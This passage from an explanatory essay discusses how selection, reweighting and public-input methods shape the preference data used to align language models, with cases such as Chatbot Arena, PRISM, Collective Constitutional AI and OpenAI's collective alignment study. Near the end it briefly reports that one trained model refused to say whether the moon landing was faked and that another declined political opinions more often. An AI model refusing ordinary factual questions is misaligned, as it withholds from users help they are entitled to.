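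Random pairs therefore can't recover average utility in general, nor the full range of people's preferences. To estimate either, a developer needs several answers from each person, choices among more than two responses, or direct measures of how strongly people prefer one response to another. The developer also needs to make assumptions that it can't fully test with those answers.

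## Can reweighting correct a selected set of comparisons?

A developer that has collected comparisons unevenly can sometimes correct for this without collecting new ones. If it knows how likely each comparison was to enter the data, it can give more weight to those that were less likely to be included and estimate what a different selection would have shown. This correction works best when software drew the pairs at random with known probabilities. It is less reliable when people chose which comparisons to answer, and it can't reveal anything about pairs that had no chance of being shown.

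### Dividing each answer by its chance

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would choose the longer response across N possible comparisons. Let y be 1 if the person would choose the longer response and 0 otherwise, and let P be the chance that the developer collects that comparison. Inverse-probability weighting divides each collected answer by its chance:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over collected comparisons of y/P

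A comparison with result y and probability P of being selected adds y/P if it is selected and nothing otherwise. On average it adds P × y/P = y, so the estimate is right on average, however uneven the probabilities are. A comparison with a one in ten chance of being selected counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar comparisons that the developer did not select.

The developer has to know or accurately estimate each comparison's chance of being selected. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) derived the bias that wrong estimates cause. If the developer assumes a chance of 20% when it is actually 10%, it counts the comparison five times instead of ten, so the comparison contributes half of what it should.

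Every comparison that matters must also have some chance of being shown. If the developer never shows a religious reply beside a secular one, there are no answers to that comparison to reweight.

Finally, the developer needs records that account for any link between selection and the answer. Suppose evening visitors see more comparisons and also like casual replies more. A developer who recorded the time of each visit can give evening and daytime visitors different weights. But if people who dislike both responses close the page without answering, the developer may have no record that distinguishes them from anyone else, and giving more weight to the remaining answers won't recover their views.

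### Weighting towards what?

The tenant's three responses from earlier show what weighting can do. Of the people asked, 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Suppose the developer shows A with B 80% of the time and each of the other pairs 10% of the time. To estimate what equal sampling would have shown, it gives each comparison the weight

weight = target frequency / actual frequency

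This is (1/3)/0.8, or 0.42, for A–B and (1/3)/0.1, or 3.33, for each of the other pairs. The table shows the wins in 1,000 comparisons.

| Response | Wins as collected | Wins after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 383 |
| B | 450 | 450 |
| C | 50 | 167 |

By the earlier argument, whichever of A and B has more wins gets the higher score. A comes first in the data as collected, but weighting puts B first.

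Equal frequencies are one sensible target, but a developer who cares most about the responses users will receive could instead weight towards pairs drawn from the finished assistant's mix of responses. Suppose the assistant will write A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. Each pair with C would then be 0.22 times as common as A–B, which is below the threshold of one third derived earlier, so A would come first. People's answers don't determine which target is right, so someone has to choose one before the developer can calculate any weights.

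The choice of target matters only when the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit. If the formula fits, the result from Pukdee and colleagues means that there is no bias to remove, so weighting just makes the scores noisier.

That noise can be substantial because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the result. By a standard approximation, 1,000 comparisons weighted as in the table are about as informative as 424 equally weighted ones. If the developer had shown A with B 98% of the time and each of the other two pairs 1% of the time, 1,000 comparisons would be only about as informative as 45 equally weighted ones. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

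### Chatbot Arena's weights

Chatbot Arena is close to the ideal case, because its software picks the models and can record the chance of each pair. Chiang and colleagues fit the site's scores by minimising a weighted version of the usual loss:

sum over votes of (1 / chance of that pair) × loss on that vote

A vote on a pair of models with a 0.1% chance of being selected counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 1% chance. By default, the weighting aims for a mix in which every pair of models counts equally.

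At that time, the site's rule for choosing pairs depended on earlier votes. This doesn't bias the estimated win rates, because the site set each pair's chance of being shown before the visitor voted. But Chiang and colleagues' confidence intervals require every pair's chance to stay above some fixed positive number. The intervals remain valid if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. In that case, a score describes the best fit to a uniform mix of pairs and would change if Arena chose a different target mix.

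Arena's weights correct only for the site's choice of which models to pair. They can't correct for visitors' choices of what to ask and whether to vote, because Arena's operators don't know how likely those choices were. Weighting also can't show how retired models would have handled prompts that became common after their removal.

### Near-copies of the same response

Selection can also be uneven because a list contains many versions of one answer, which often happens when a developer samples responses from a language model. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, argue that adding a near-copy of a response shouldn't change the scores much, since it provides little new information about what people want. They prove that under standard reward-model training a near-copy can change the scores substantially, however similar it is to the original and even if the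 data contain the true share of people who prefer each response in every pair.

In the tenant example, equal sampling puts B first because B has the highest average share of wins. Now suppose the developer adds five reworded versions of A and again compares all pairs equally often. Each version of A wins half its comparisons with the other versions, 55% against B and 60% against C, for an average of 52.1%. B wins 45% against each of the six versions of A and 90% against C, for an average of 51.4%. A now comes first, because B's narrow loss to A counts six times and its large win over C counts once.

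Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data, and a comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. Near-copies therefore split one region between them. If A, B and C started with equal regions, the six versions of A would share a third of the total weight, and B would come first again.

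In one of their examples, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of one of the responses weighted 0.375. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original falls to 0.025, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The weights of the other two responses fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

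Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the scores. The proof assumes that each annotator values similar responses similarly and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. Real datasets rarely meet the second condition, since many responses appear in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option.

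Procaccia and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-4o-mini write answers to "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions focusing on romance scored highest on average in the original data, but those focusing on art scored highest once the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics hardly changed. The experiment used only one prompt and artificial annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

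The weighted method has a target distribution too. It approximates the scores a developer would get if the data contained every possible response, spread evenly over the space. But the developer chooses how to turn text into points and where the space ends. An even spread may also give much weight to strange answers that few people would want to read. The method does not fill gaps in the data either. If the data contain no religious replies, the method gives the weight from their part of the space to whichever secular reply is nearest.

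### Effects that reverse when the mix changes

Political scientists face the same problem in conjoint surveys, which show people pairs of invented profiles, such as election candidates, and ask which they prefer. The researcher randomises many features at once and estimates how much each matters on average. That average depends on the other features in the profiles. For instance, someone might favour a woman over a man if both want to cut military spending, but not if both want to increase it.

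de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed a study in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of candidates with 13 randomised features. The original researchers, Ono and Burden, had made every combination equally likely. As a result, two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Of the 296 real Republican legislators in the comparison data, only three were. The reanalysis estimated the effect of being a woman on a congressional candidate's chance of winning under three mixes of profiles.

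| Mix of candidate profiles | Effect of being a woman | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | −0.09 points | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Like real Republican legislators | −1.98 points | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Like real Democratic legislators | +5.69 points | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The original data seemed to show that a congressional candidate's gender made no difference, but with realistic profiles, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

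The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the table suggests. De la Cuesta and colleagues simulated the surveys in the last two rows instead of running new ones with realistic profiles. They fitted a statistical model to the old answers and treated it as the truth, so the narrow intervals show how precise such surveys might be but leave out the uncertainty in the model. When they instead adjusted the original answers directly, for presidential and congressional candidates together, the estimates were −2.87 points for the Republican mix and +2.84 for the Democratic one, and both intervals included zero.

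The mix doesn't always matter. Among presidential candidates, women had a disadvantage of around 2.4 points under the uniform mix and a similar one under both realistic mixes. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the change in a feature's estimated effect from one mix to another depends on how different the mixes are and how strongly that feature interacts with the others. In this case, gender hardly interacted with the other features.

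They recommend choosing the target before the survey and drawing profiles from it, because correcting a very different mix afterwards loses a lot of precision. Researchers seldom do this. In the political science articles they reviewed from 2014 to 2018, 88% used the uniform mix, and fewer than 4% of studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice.

Preference datasets can be used to estimate effects such as how much bullet points change a response's chance of being preferred. A developer could adjust such an estimate to a different mix of prompts only if the data contained enough prompts of each kind to show how the effect varies between them.

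### Ratings that people choose to give

On many websites, users rather than a developer or researcher choose what to rate, and they mostly rate things they expect to like. Schnabel and colleagues tested whether weighting could correct for this in recommender systems, which predict the films, songs or products a person will enjoy.

They first used partly simulated film ratings, so that they knew everyone's opinion of every film. They compared two flawed sets of predictions, one that gave five stars to many films people would rate one star, and another that gave five stars to many films people would rate four stars. The first set was worse, with an average error of 0.102 compared with 0.026. But people rarely volunteer one-star ratings, so most of the first set's mistakes were missing from the volunteered ratings. Judged on those ratings alone, its error appeared to be 0.011, compared with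 0.173 for the second set. Weighting by the known chances recovered both true errors.

On a real website, nobody knows those chances, and they probably depend on the rating itself. Schnabel and colleagues estimated them for a Yahoo music service by combining the volunteered ratings with a small random sample:

chance of rating a song, given r stars = (share of r stars among volunteered ratings × overall chance of rating) / (share of r stars among random songs)

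If five-star ratings made up 40% of volunteered ratings but only 10% of ratings of random songs, people would be four times as likely to rate a song they would give five stars as a song picked at random. Each five-star rating would then get a quarter of the usual weight.

The service had more than 300,000 volunteered ratings from 15,400 users. It had also asked 5,400 of them to rate ten songs chosen at random. The researchers used 5% of these random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the chances and tested their predictions on the rest. Weighting cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a second experiment, 290 online workers rated 24 coats that they had looked at in a mock shop and 16 random ones. The researchers estimated the chances from facts about the workers and coats, without any random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

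The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the random sample caused the larger gain. But the first shows that a few thousand random ratings can make hundreds of thousands of selected ones much more useful. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) found, on partly simulated data, that weighting also helped a system that asked people about just 35 topics. A developer could reserve a few per cent of its comparisons for random pairs and use them to estimate and correct for the selection in the rest.

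The Yahoo method assumes that the chance of observing a given rating is the same for every song and person. If fans of one singer rate everything that singer records, the weights will be wrong for those songs. Schnabel and colleagues found in simulations that weighting with even quite poor estimates of these chances did no worse than ignoring selection. However, selection in those simulations did depend only on the rating.

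### When the answer decides what stays in the data

A developer can also create this kind of selection while cleaning its data. It might drop ties, or comparisons on which annotators disagree, because they look like noise.

Suppose 30% of people prefer A to B, 20% prefer B to A, and 50% have no preference. If ties are excluded, A wins 60% of comparisons. That percentage is correct for people who have a preference, but a reward model would learn the same difference in reward from a pair on which everyone had a preference and 60% chose A, so the difference doesn't reflect that half of the population had no preference between A and B.

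Dropping disputed comparisons can reverse a majority. Suppose 58% of people prefer a candid response to a gentle one on nine prompts out of ten, and only 5% do on the tenth. The candid response wins 52.7% of choices overall. Now suppose the developer asks five people about each prompt and keeps only unanimous verdicts. Unanimity is rare on the first nine prompts but common on the tenth, so the candid response wins 40% of the verdicts that remain. If the developer has deleted the disputed comparisons, reweighting can't restore them, because the filter gave them no chance of staying in the data.

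If the filter keeps some of every kind of answer, a method that Charles Manski and Steven Lerman published in 1977 can help. They studied surveys of travellers, which often recruit people according to the choice they have already made, for instance by interviewing bus passengers on buses. Their weights are

weight = share of the population making a choice / share of the sample making it

If 10% of commuters take the bus but half of the sample does, each bus passenger gets a weight of 0.2 and each other commuter gets 1.8. A researcher can then study how fares or journey times affect people's choices without overstating the popularity of buses.

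Suppose a developer collects 600 votes for A and 400 for B, then keeps all the votes for B but only a random 200 of those for A. If it recorded the original totals, it can count each remaining vote for A three times and recover A's 60% share. Without those totals, the method is circular, because choosing the weights requires knowing the population's share for each response, which is what the developer wanted to learn from the votes.

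The economist James Heckman developed another approach in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. His model has one equation for whether a person appears in the data and another for the outcome. It allows the unmeasured causes of appearing in the data to be related to those of the outcome, and usually assumes that both follow bell curves. Reliable results also require an exclusion restriction, which is a variable that affects whether a person appears in the data but does not directly affect the outcome.

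For annotators who may skip a comparison, a randomly assigned bonus for answering could do this. Suppose that half of the people without a bonus answer, and 60% of them choose A. With a bonus, 80% answer, and 54% of them choose A. If the bonus never puts anyone off, we can work out what the extra 30% of people chose:

(0.80 × 54% − 0.50 × 60%) / 0.30 = 44%

The more reluctant annotators like A less. If this trend continued in a straight line, 34% of the people who still didn't answer would prefer A, and the whole population would be evenly split. Heckman's model also extends the trend, but along a curve whose shape depends on the model's assumptions. Without any assumption about the fifth of the population that didn't answer, A's true share could be anywhere from 43.2% to 63.2%.

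The bonus would be a poor choice if it made people rush and pick the shorter response, because it would then affect the answers as well as who gave them. Without an exclusion restriction, the model can separate selection from preference only by relying on the assumed shape of the curves, and small departures from that shape can change the result greatly.

### Weighting the people who answered

All of these methods correct for which comparisons enter the data. Pollsters more often need to correct for who answers, and one of their major successes came from correcting a survey of video game players.

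*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

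The researchers used multilevel regression with poststratification. Poststratification divides people into cells, such as young men with degrees in Ohio, and weights each cell's result by its size in the population:

estimate = sum over cells of (cell's population × cell's estimated support) / total population

Suppose a sample has two cells, men and women, and 40% of the men and 55% of the women support a candidate. If the sample is 93% male, the raw figure for support is 41%. Weighting the cells to match an electorate that is 47% male gives a corrected figure of 48%.

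Wang and colleagues used eight characteristics: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Their combinations form 176,256 cells with about two respondents each on average, far too few to estimate each cell separately. Multilevel regression instead estimates an effect for each characteristic and combines the effects to predict every cell. It pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average, because a handful of answers could otherwise produce extreme results. The researchers took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

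The day before the election, the reweighted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. The median error across the states and Washington, DC, was 1.8 points. This accuracy is impressive, but it depends on respondents being similar to others in the same cell. That is easier to believe when the cells include party and past vote, which predict a person's next vote very well. A developer may know its annotators' ages and countries, but there is no obvious equivalent of a past vote for predicting whether someone wants blunt answers. The developer also has no equivalent of an election result to check its estimate against.

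Reweighting by the wrong characteristics can fail to correct for selection that depends on people's opinions. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that campaign events in 2012 changed who answered polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. Gelman explains elsewhere that supporters become more likely to answer when their candidate is doing well, so a small change in opinion looks like a large swing. A developer could have a similar problem if satisfied users answer its requests for feedback while unhappy users leave.

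### When more answers make the mistake look certain

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three large surveys' estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
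|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

All three surveys weighted their answers. Delphi-Facebook didn't weight by education or race, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points even after weighting. But the Household Pulse weighted by both and was still wrong by 14 points. Within groups of the same age, sex, race and education, the people who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't.

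The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had published a formula in 2018 that explains why such large samples can be so wrong. For an unweighted survey of n people from a population of N,

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population, which is about 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so the square root is about 32 for 250,000 answers. A correlation of 0.011 would then produce an error of 17 percentage points. In a random sample, the correlation would typically be below 0.0001.

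Bradley and colleagues also calculated what size of random sample would give errors as large. For Delphi-Facebook in April 2021, it was fewer than ten people. The survey's published margin of error was tiny because the usual formula accounts only for chance error. Collecting more answers in the same way would have made the margin even smaller without moving the estimate closer to the truth.

Comparisons between groups were also unreliable. In March, the two large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccine uptake barely agreed with the official ranking, although they matched it much more closely by May.

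Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. Its 95% intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. It also needed less weighting than the other two surveys, which suggests that its accuracy came more from careful recruitment than from later correction.

A developer with millions of votes from its own users could have the same problem as the Delphi-Facebook survey. Weighting by age and country would help if those characteristics explained who votes. To look for signs that they don't, the developer could pay for a small, carefully recruited sample to judge some of the same pairs, and treat any large difference from the weighted votes as a warning.

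### How wrong could the missing answers make us?

When weighting can't recover an answer, researchers can still find out how much the missing answers could matter by calculating the result for every value those answers could take. Manski developed this approach starting in the late 1980s.

Suppose a developer asks about a set of topics that covers 70% of what matters to a population, and 70% of people's answers support its current policy. The supportive answers account for 0.7 × 70%, or 49%, of the total. If everyone opposed the policy on the other topics, overall support would be 49%. If everyone supported it, the figure would be 49% + 30%, or 79%. In general,

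coverage × support ≤ overall support ≤ coverage × support + (1 − coverage)

The developer therefore can't be sure of a majority, even with an unlimited number of answers. When coverage is 70%, the range is always 30 points wide, and the developer can narrow it only by asking about the missing topics or making assumptions about them. If the developer could justify assuming that support on those topics is between 30% and 70%, the range would shrink to between 58% and 70%, and the developer could be sure of a majority.

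Bounds can also show that a missing comparison is unlikely to change a result. In the tenant example, suppose the developer never compared A with C but wants to rank the responses by their average share of wins under equal sampling. B's average is 67.5%. A wins 55% against B, so its average would exceed B's only if more than 80% of people preferred A to C. C's average would be at most 55%, so it can't exceed B's. A developer who thinks so large a majority for A over C is implausible can rank B first without comparing the two, and anyone who disagrees can test that pair.

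Coverage is the hardest number to find. Someone has to list what matters to people and decide how much each item counts, and a developer who has overlooked a topic will overestimate coverage. People's own suggestions can give a rough idea. In the survey about jobs described earlier, nearly 60% of the open answers were missing from the researchers' list. If we took coverage to be 40%, then 70% support on the listed items would be compatible with overall support anywhere from 28% to 88%.

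## What changes when people can set the questions themselves?

Reweighting can't recover an option missing from the list, but participants may be able to add it. When New York's city government asked residents how to make the city greener, participants contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. Organisers of such projects still choose the opening question, approve submissions and interpret the votes. In the AI projects described here, the developer also decided which results to act on.

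### What people ask for when nobody lists the options

The annotators of the PRISM dataset, who wrote many of its prompts, also answered an open question. They had to imagine instructing an AI model and describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave and what they didn't want to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers using a checklist of about 50 values they adapted from earlier research. The table shows how many people asked for some of these values or for their opposites.

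| Value | People who asked for it | People who asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 6 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 |
| Protection from harm | 319 | 0 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people mentioned, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources and expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. People also attached conditions that they couldn't express by voting between two responses, such as that the model should never sound human unless the user asks it to.

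Like other open questions, this one measured what came to mind first. The half who didn't mention truthfulness presumably don't want false answers either. The question also steered people a little by suggesting that a model might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many people who asked for adaptable behaviour drew the same distinction. Sorting the answers also took judgement. When a second person coded a tenth of them, the agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them in Africa, South America or Asia.

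Still, open answers can reveal wishes that people's choices in comparisons would contradict. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM's annotators had with language models. Twelve contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the response with the most mistakes. People who want the truth can pick a less accurate answer because they can't tell which one is true. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

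Only 229 of the 1,500 respondents said anything about whether a model should seem human. Someone has to ask the other 1,271 about it to find out what they think.

### Voting on each other's ideas

Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, designed a survey that participants can add to while it runs. The organiser writes one question and a few "seed" ideas. Participants see two ideas at a time and vote for the better one, as often as they like. They can also submit their own ideas at any point, and later participants vote on the ones the organiser approves.

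The New York Mayor's Office used this method from October 2010 to January 2011 to gather ideas for PlaNYC, the city's sustainability plan. It started with 25 seed ideas. In total, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas, and the office approved 244 of those ideas for voting. The most popular idea, a ban on fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, came from a participant. Staff told the researchers they would have written something more general about protecting the watershed. Another successful submission proposed plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they don't run their engines in port. This fell between the office's work on energy and its work on freight, and staff thought they might not have prioritised it themselves.

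Participants supplied eight of the top ten ideas, but they had also supplied 91% of all the ideas. Two of the organisers' 25 seed ideas reached the top ten (8%), compared with 8 of the participants' 244 submissions (3%). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development ran a similar survey on education, with much the same result. Participants supplied seven of its top ten ideas, but each seed was nearly twice as likely as a submission to reach the top ten.

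Submissions did well, despite a lower average score than the seeds, because there were many of them and their quality varied widely. Suppose seed ideas score 55 on average with a standard deviation of 10, while submissions average 48 with a standard deviation of 15. The best of 25 seeds would typically score about 75, and the best of 244 submissions about 90. Organisers who want to find the most popular idea should therefore accept many submissions, even if most are worse than their own ideas.

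### Late ideas, busy voters and near-copies

The 269 active ideas in the New York survey form 36,046 pairs, so there was less than one response per pair. Each idea still appeared in about 237 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its share of wins to within about 6 percentage points. But an idea submitted in the last week has had little time to collect votes. Salganik and Levy's software partly makes up for this by showing pairs with few votes more often. Until a cap applies, it shows a pair with no votes ten times as often as a pair with nine.

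The live score on the website treats ideas with few votes rather generously:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

An idea that has won all of its first three comparisons scores 80, while one that has won 160 out of 240 scores 67, although the evidence for the second is much stronger. Someone who votes 100 times also has 100 times the influence on the scores of someone who votes once. For their analysis, Salganik and Levy used a slower method that estimates how much each participant values each idea. If a participant never saw an idea, the method estimates its value to them from other participants' votes, so it works only if the people who voted on an idea resemble those who came too early to see it. It fails when a campaign group submits an idea and then sends its members to vote, because those members differ from the earlier participants.

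Both scores estimate how often an idea would beat a randomly chosen rival, so they share a weakness of Borda scores. Participants could raise a proposal's score by submitting several rewordings of it, as in the tenant example. The organiser can prevent this by rejecting duplicates. But an organiser who dislikes a proposal could misuse this power, for instance by calling the proposal a duplicate of something milder. The Mayor's Office rejected 220 of the 464 submissions as inappropriate or duplicative. An organiser can make such decisions easier to check by publishing each rejected idea with the reason.

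The people who propose ideas are also a small and unusual group. If the office had accepted only one idea per person, it would have lost nearly half the submissions, which implies that only about one participant in six submitted anything. This figure is rough because the office also uploaded ideas from public meetings in bulk and kept no record of which ones. The 2015 version of *Wiki Surveys* reports that the same limit would have removed about 40% of submissions in the education survey. The voters weren't a random sample of New Yorkers either, but organisers can fix that more easily by letting anyone propose ideas and recruiting a representative panel to vote on them all.

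### A chatbot's principles from public statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public propose principles for training a language model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The project built on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, whose written principles are called a constitution.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement, before adding their own.

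The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing principles. In pilots without seeds, people had often proposed things outside the project's scope. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the final result, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But everyone had to read other people's statements before writing one, and the first participants read mostly seeds, so the seeds may have influenced what statements people thought were suitable.

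Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they judged irrelevant. For example, they rejected proposals that the AI should report illegal activity and that it should know about all current events, because changing the model's principles couldn't give it the means to do either. Many chatbots can now search the web, so the second proposal was more practical than it seemed. Developers can use a list of rejected proposals to learn what people want from the whole product, even when training alone can't provide it.

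### Choosing statements that both camps accept

Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote. In this case it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its consensus score is 0.285, although about 72% of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group agree with scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have become a principle. This formula gives each of the two groups something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Smaller minorities have no such protection, because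 a statement that a tenth of each group strongly objects to still scores 0.81 and passes if everyone else supports it.

Some statements probably passed or failed by chance. The participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, or about 139 per statement, of which roughly 49 would have come from the smaller group. With so few votes, the standard error of a consensus score near the cut-off is about 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70. If that was its true score, it would pass in about a third of repeated surveys.

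The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not on the voting. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they too had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable and the training to work without changes. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They gave no extra weight to principles that people cared about more, and set no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

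Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and hoped that public input could "transcend partisan divides". Much of this agreement may be due to how general the statements were. Hardly anyone opposes respect in general, but people may disagree about whether a particular blunt answer is respectful, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an example from the Global AI Dialogues, a project that asked people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan about AI. Participants in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible, but the Nigerians meant that its output should be good quality, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to each student.

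### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a barely significant difference that would correspond to winning 53% of comparisons.

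The public model also gave opinions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give a political opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that declines may be closer to what they wanted than one that shares their views. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

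These differences fit the two constitutions, but nobody measured how closely the public model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write such constitutions, noted that this question was still open for models trained with Constitutional AI. Anthropic also still controlled the comparisons. For both models, it used the same harmful prompts to generate pairs of responses and the same human feedback on helpfulness. If few of the resulting pairs differed in accessibility, the principle about disability would have had little effect on training. Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

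The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in 2026 that they had found no other attempt to make Constitutional AI more participatory.

### Public rankings of OpenAI's examples

OpenAI's largest public-input project, *Collective alignment* (2025), gave people less control over the agenda. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people to find out whether they agreed with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States, and all of them could read English.

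OpenAI selected artificial prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree and generated four responses to each, three of them meant to cover a realistic range of opinions. The participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, each ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts, explained their rankings, and scored criteria that OpenAI had written. They could also add their own criteria. This design avoids the problem of four nearly identical answers, and the explanations can reveal reasons that rankings don't show. But participants didn't propose topics, so they could rank answers only on subjects that the prompts raised.

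OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it may seem. As OpenAI points out, the reasoning model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. The model might have predicted people's rankings fairly well without the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses with and without the document. The difference in agreement would show how much the rules contribute.

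OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher noticed subtler patterns, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated system could handle far more data. OpenAI didn't ask the participants afterward whether the proposals were what they had meant.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but rejected tailored political content and erotica for adults. The rankings couldn't capture some reasons for caution. For example, someone judging a single persuasive message has no reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending millions of them, each adapted to its reader.

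The proposal on erotica shows that a public vote may have little to do with the final decision. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for such a feature after all. By March 2026, the company was retreating from those plans. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to technical problems, including trouble filtering out references to incest and bestiality, and to a new focus on business customers. Nothing suggests that the participants' preferences changed in the meantime.

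In a follow-up on its alignment blog, OpenAI reused the prompts from the first study. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10, which recorded both which side they took and how much they cared. They could also add their own criteria, as in the "other" box of an ordinary survey, but OpenAI didn't show these to anyone else, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. A wiki survey would have shown the new criteria to later participants to measure how many agreed.

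### Statements that no participant wrote

In all of these projects, someone has to write a proposal before others can support it. A position many people would accept may never come up, particularly if it is a compromise that nobody thinks of first. *Generative Social Choice* (Sara Fish and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by using a language model to write statements on behalf of groups.

Suppose 100 people write down their views on a subject, and the organisers want five statements that represent them, each standing for 20 people. The method works in rounds:

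1. The language model looks for the statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, judged by the least enthusiastic of the 20.
2. The organisers assign that statement to those 20 people and set them aside.
3. They repeat this with everyone who is left, until they have five statements.

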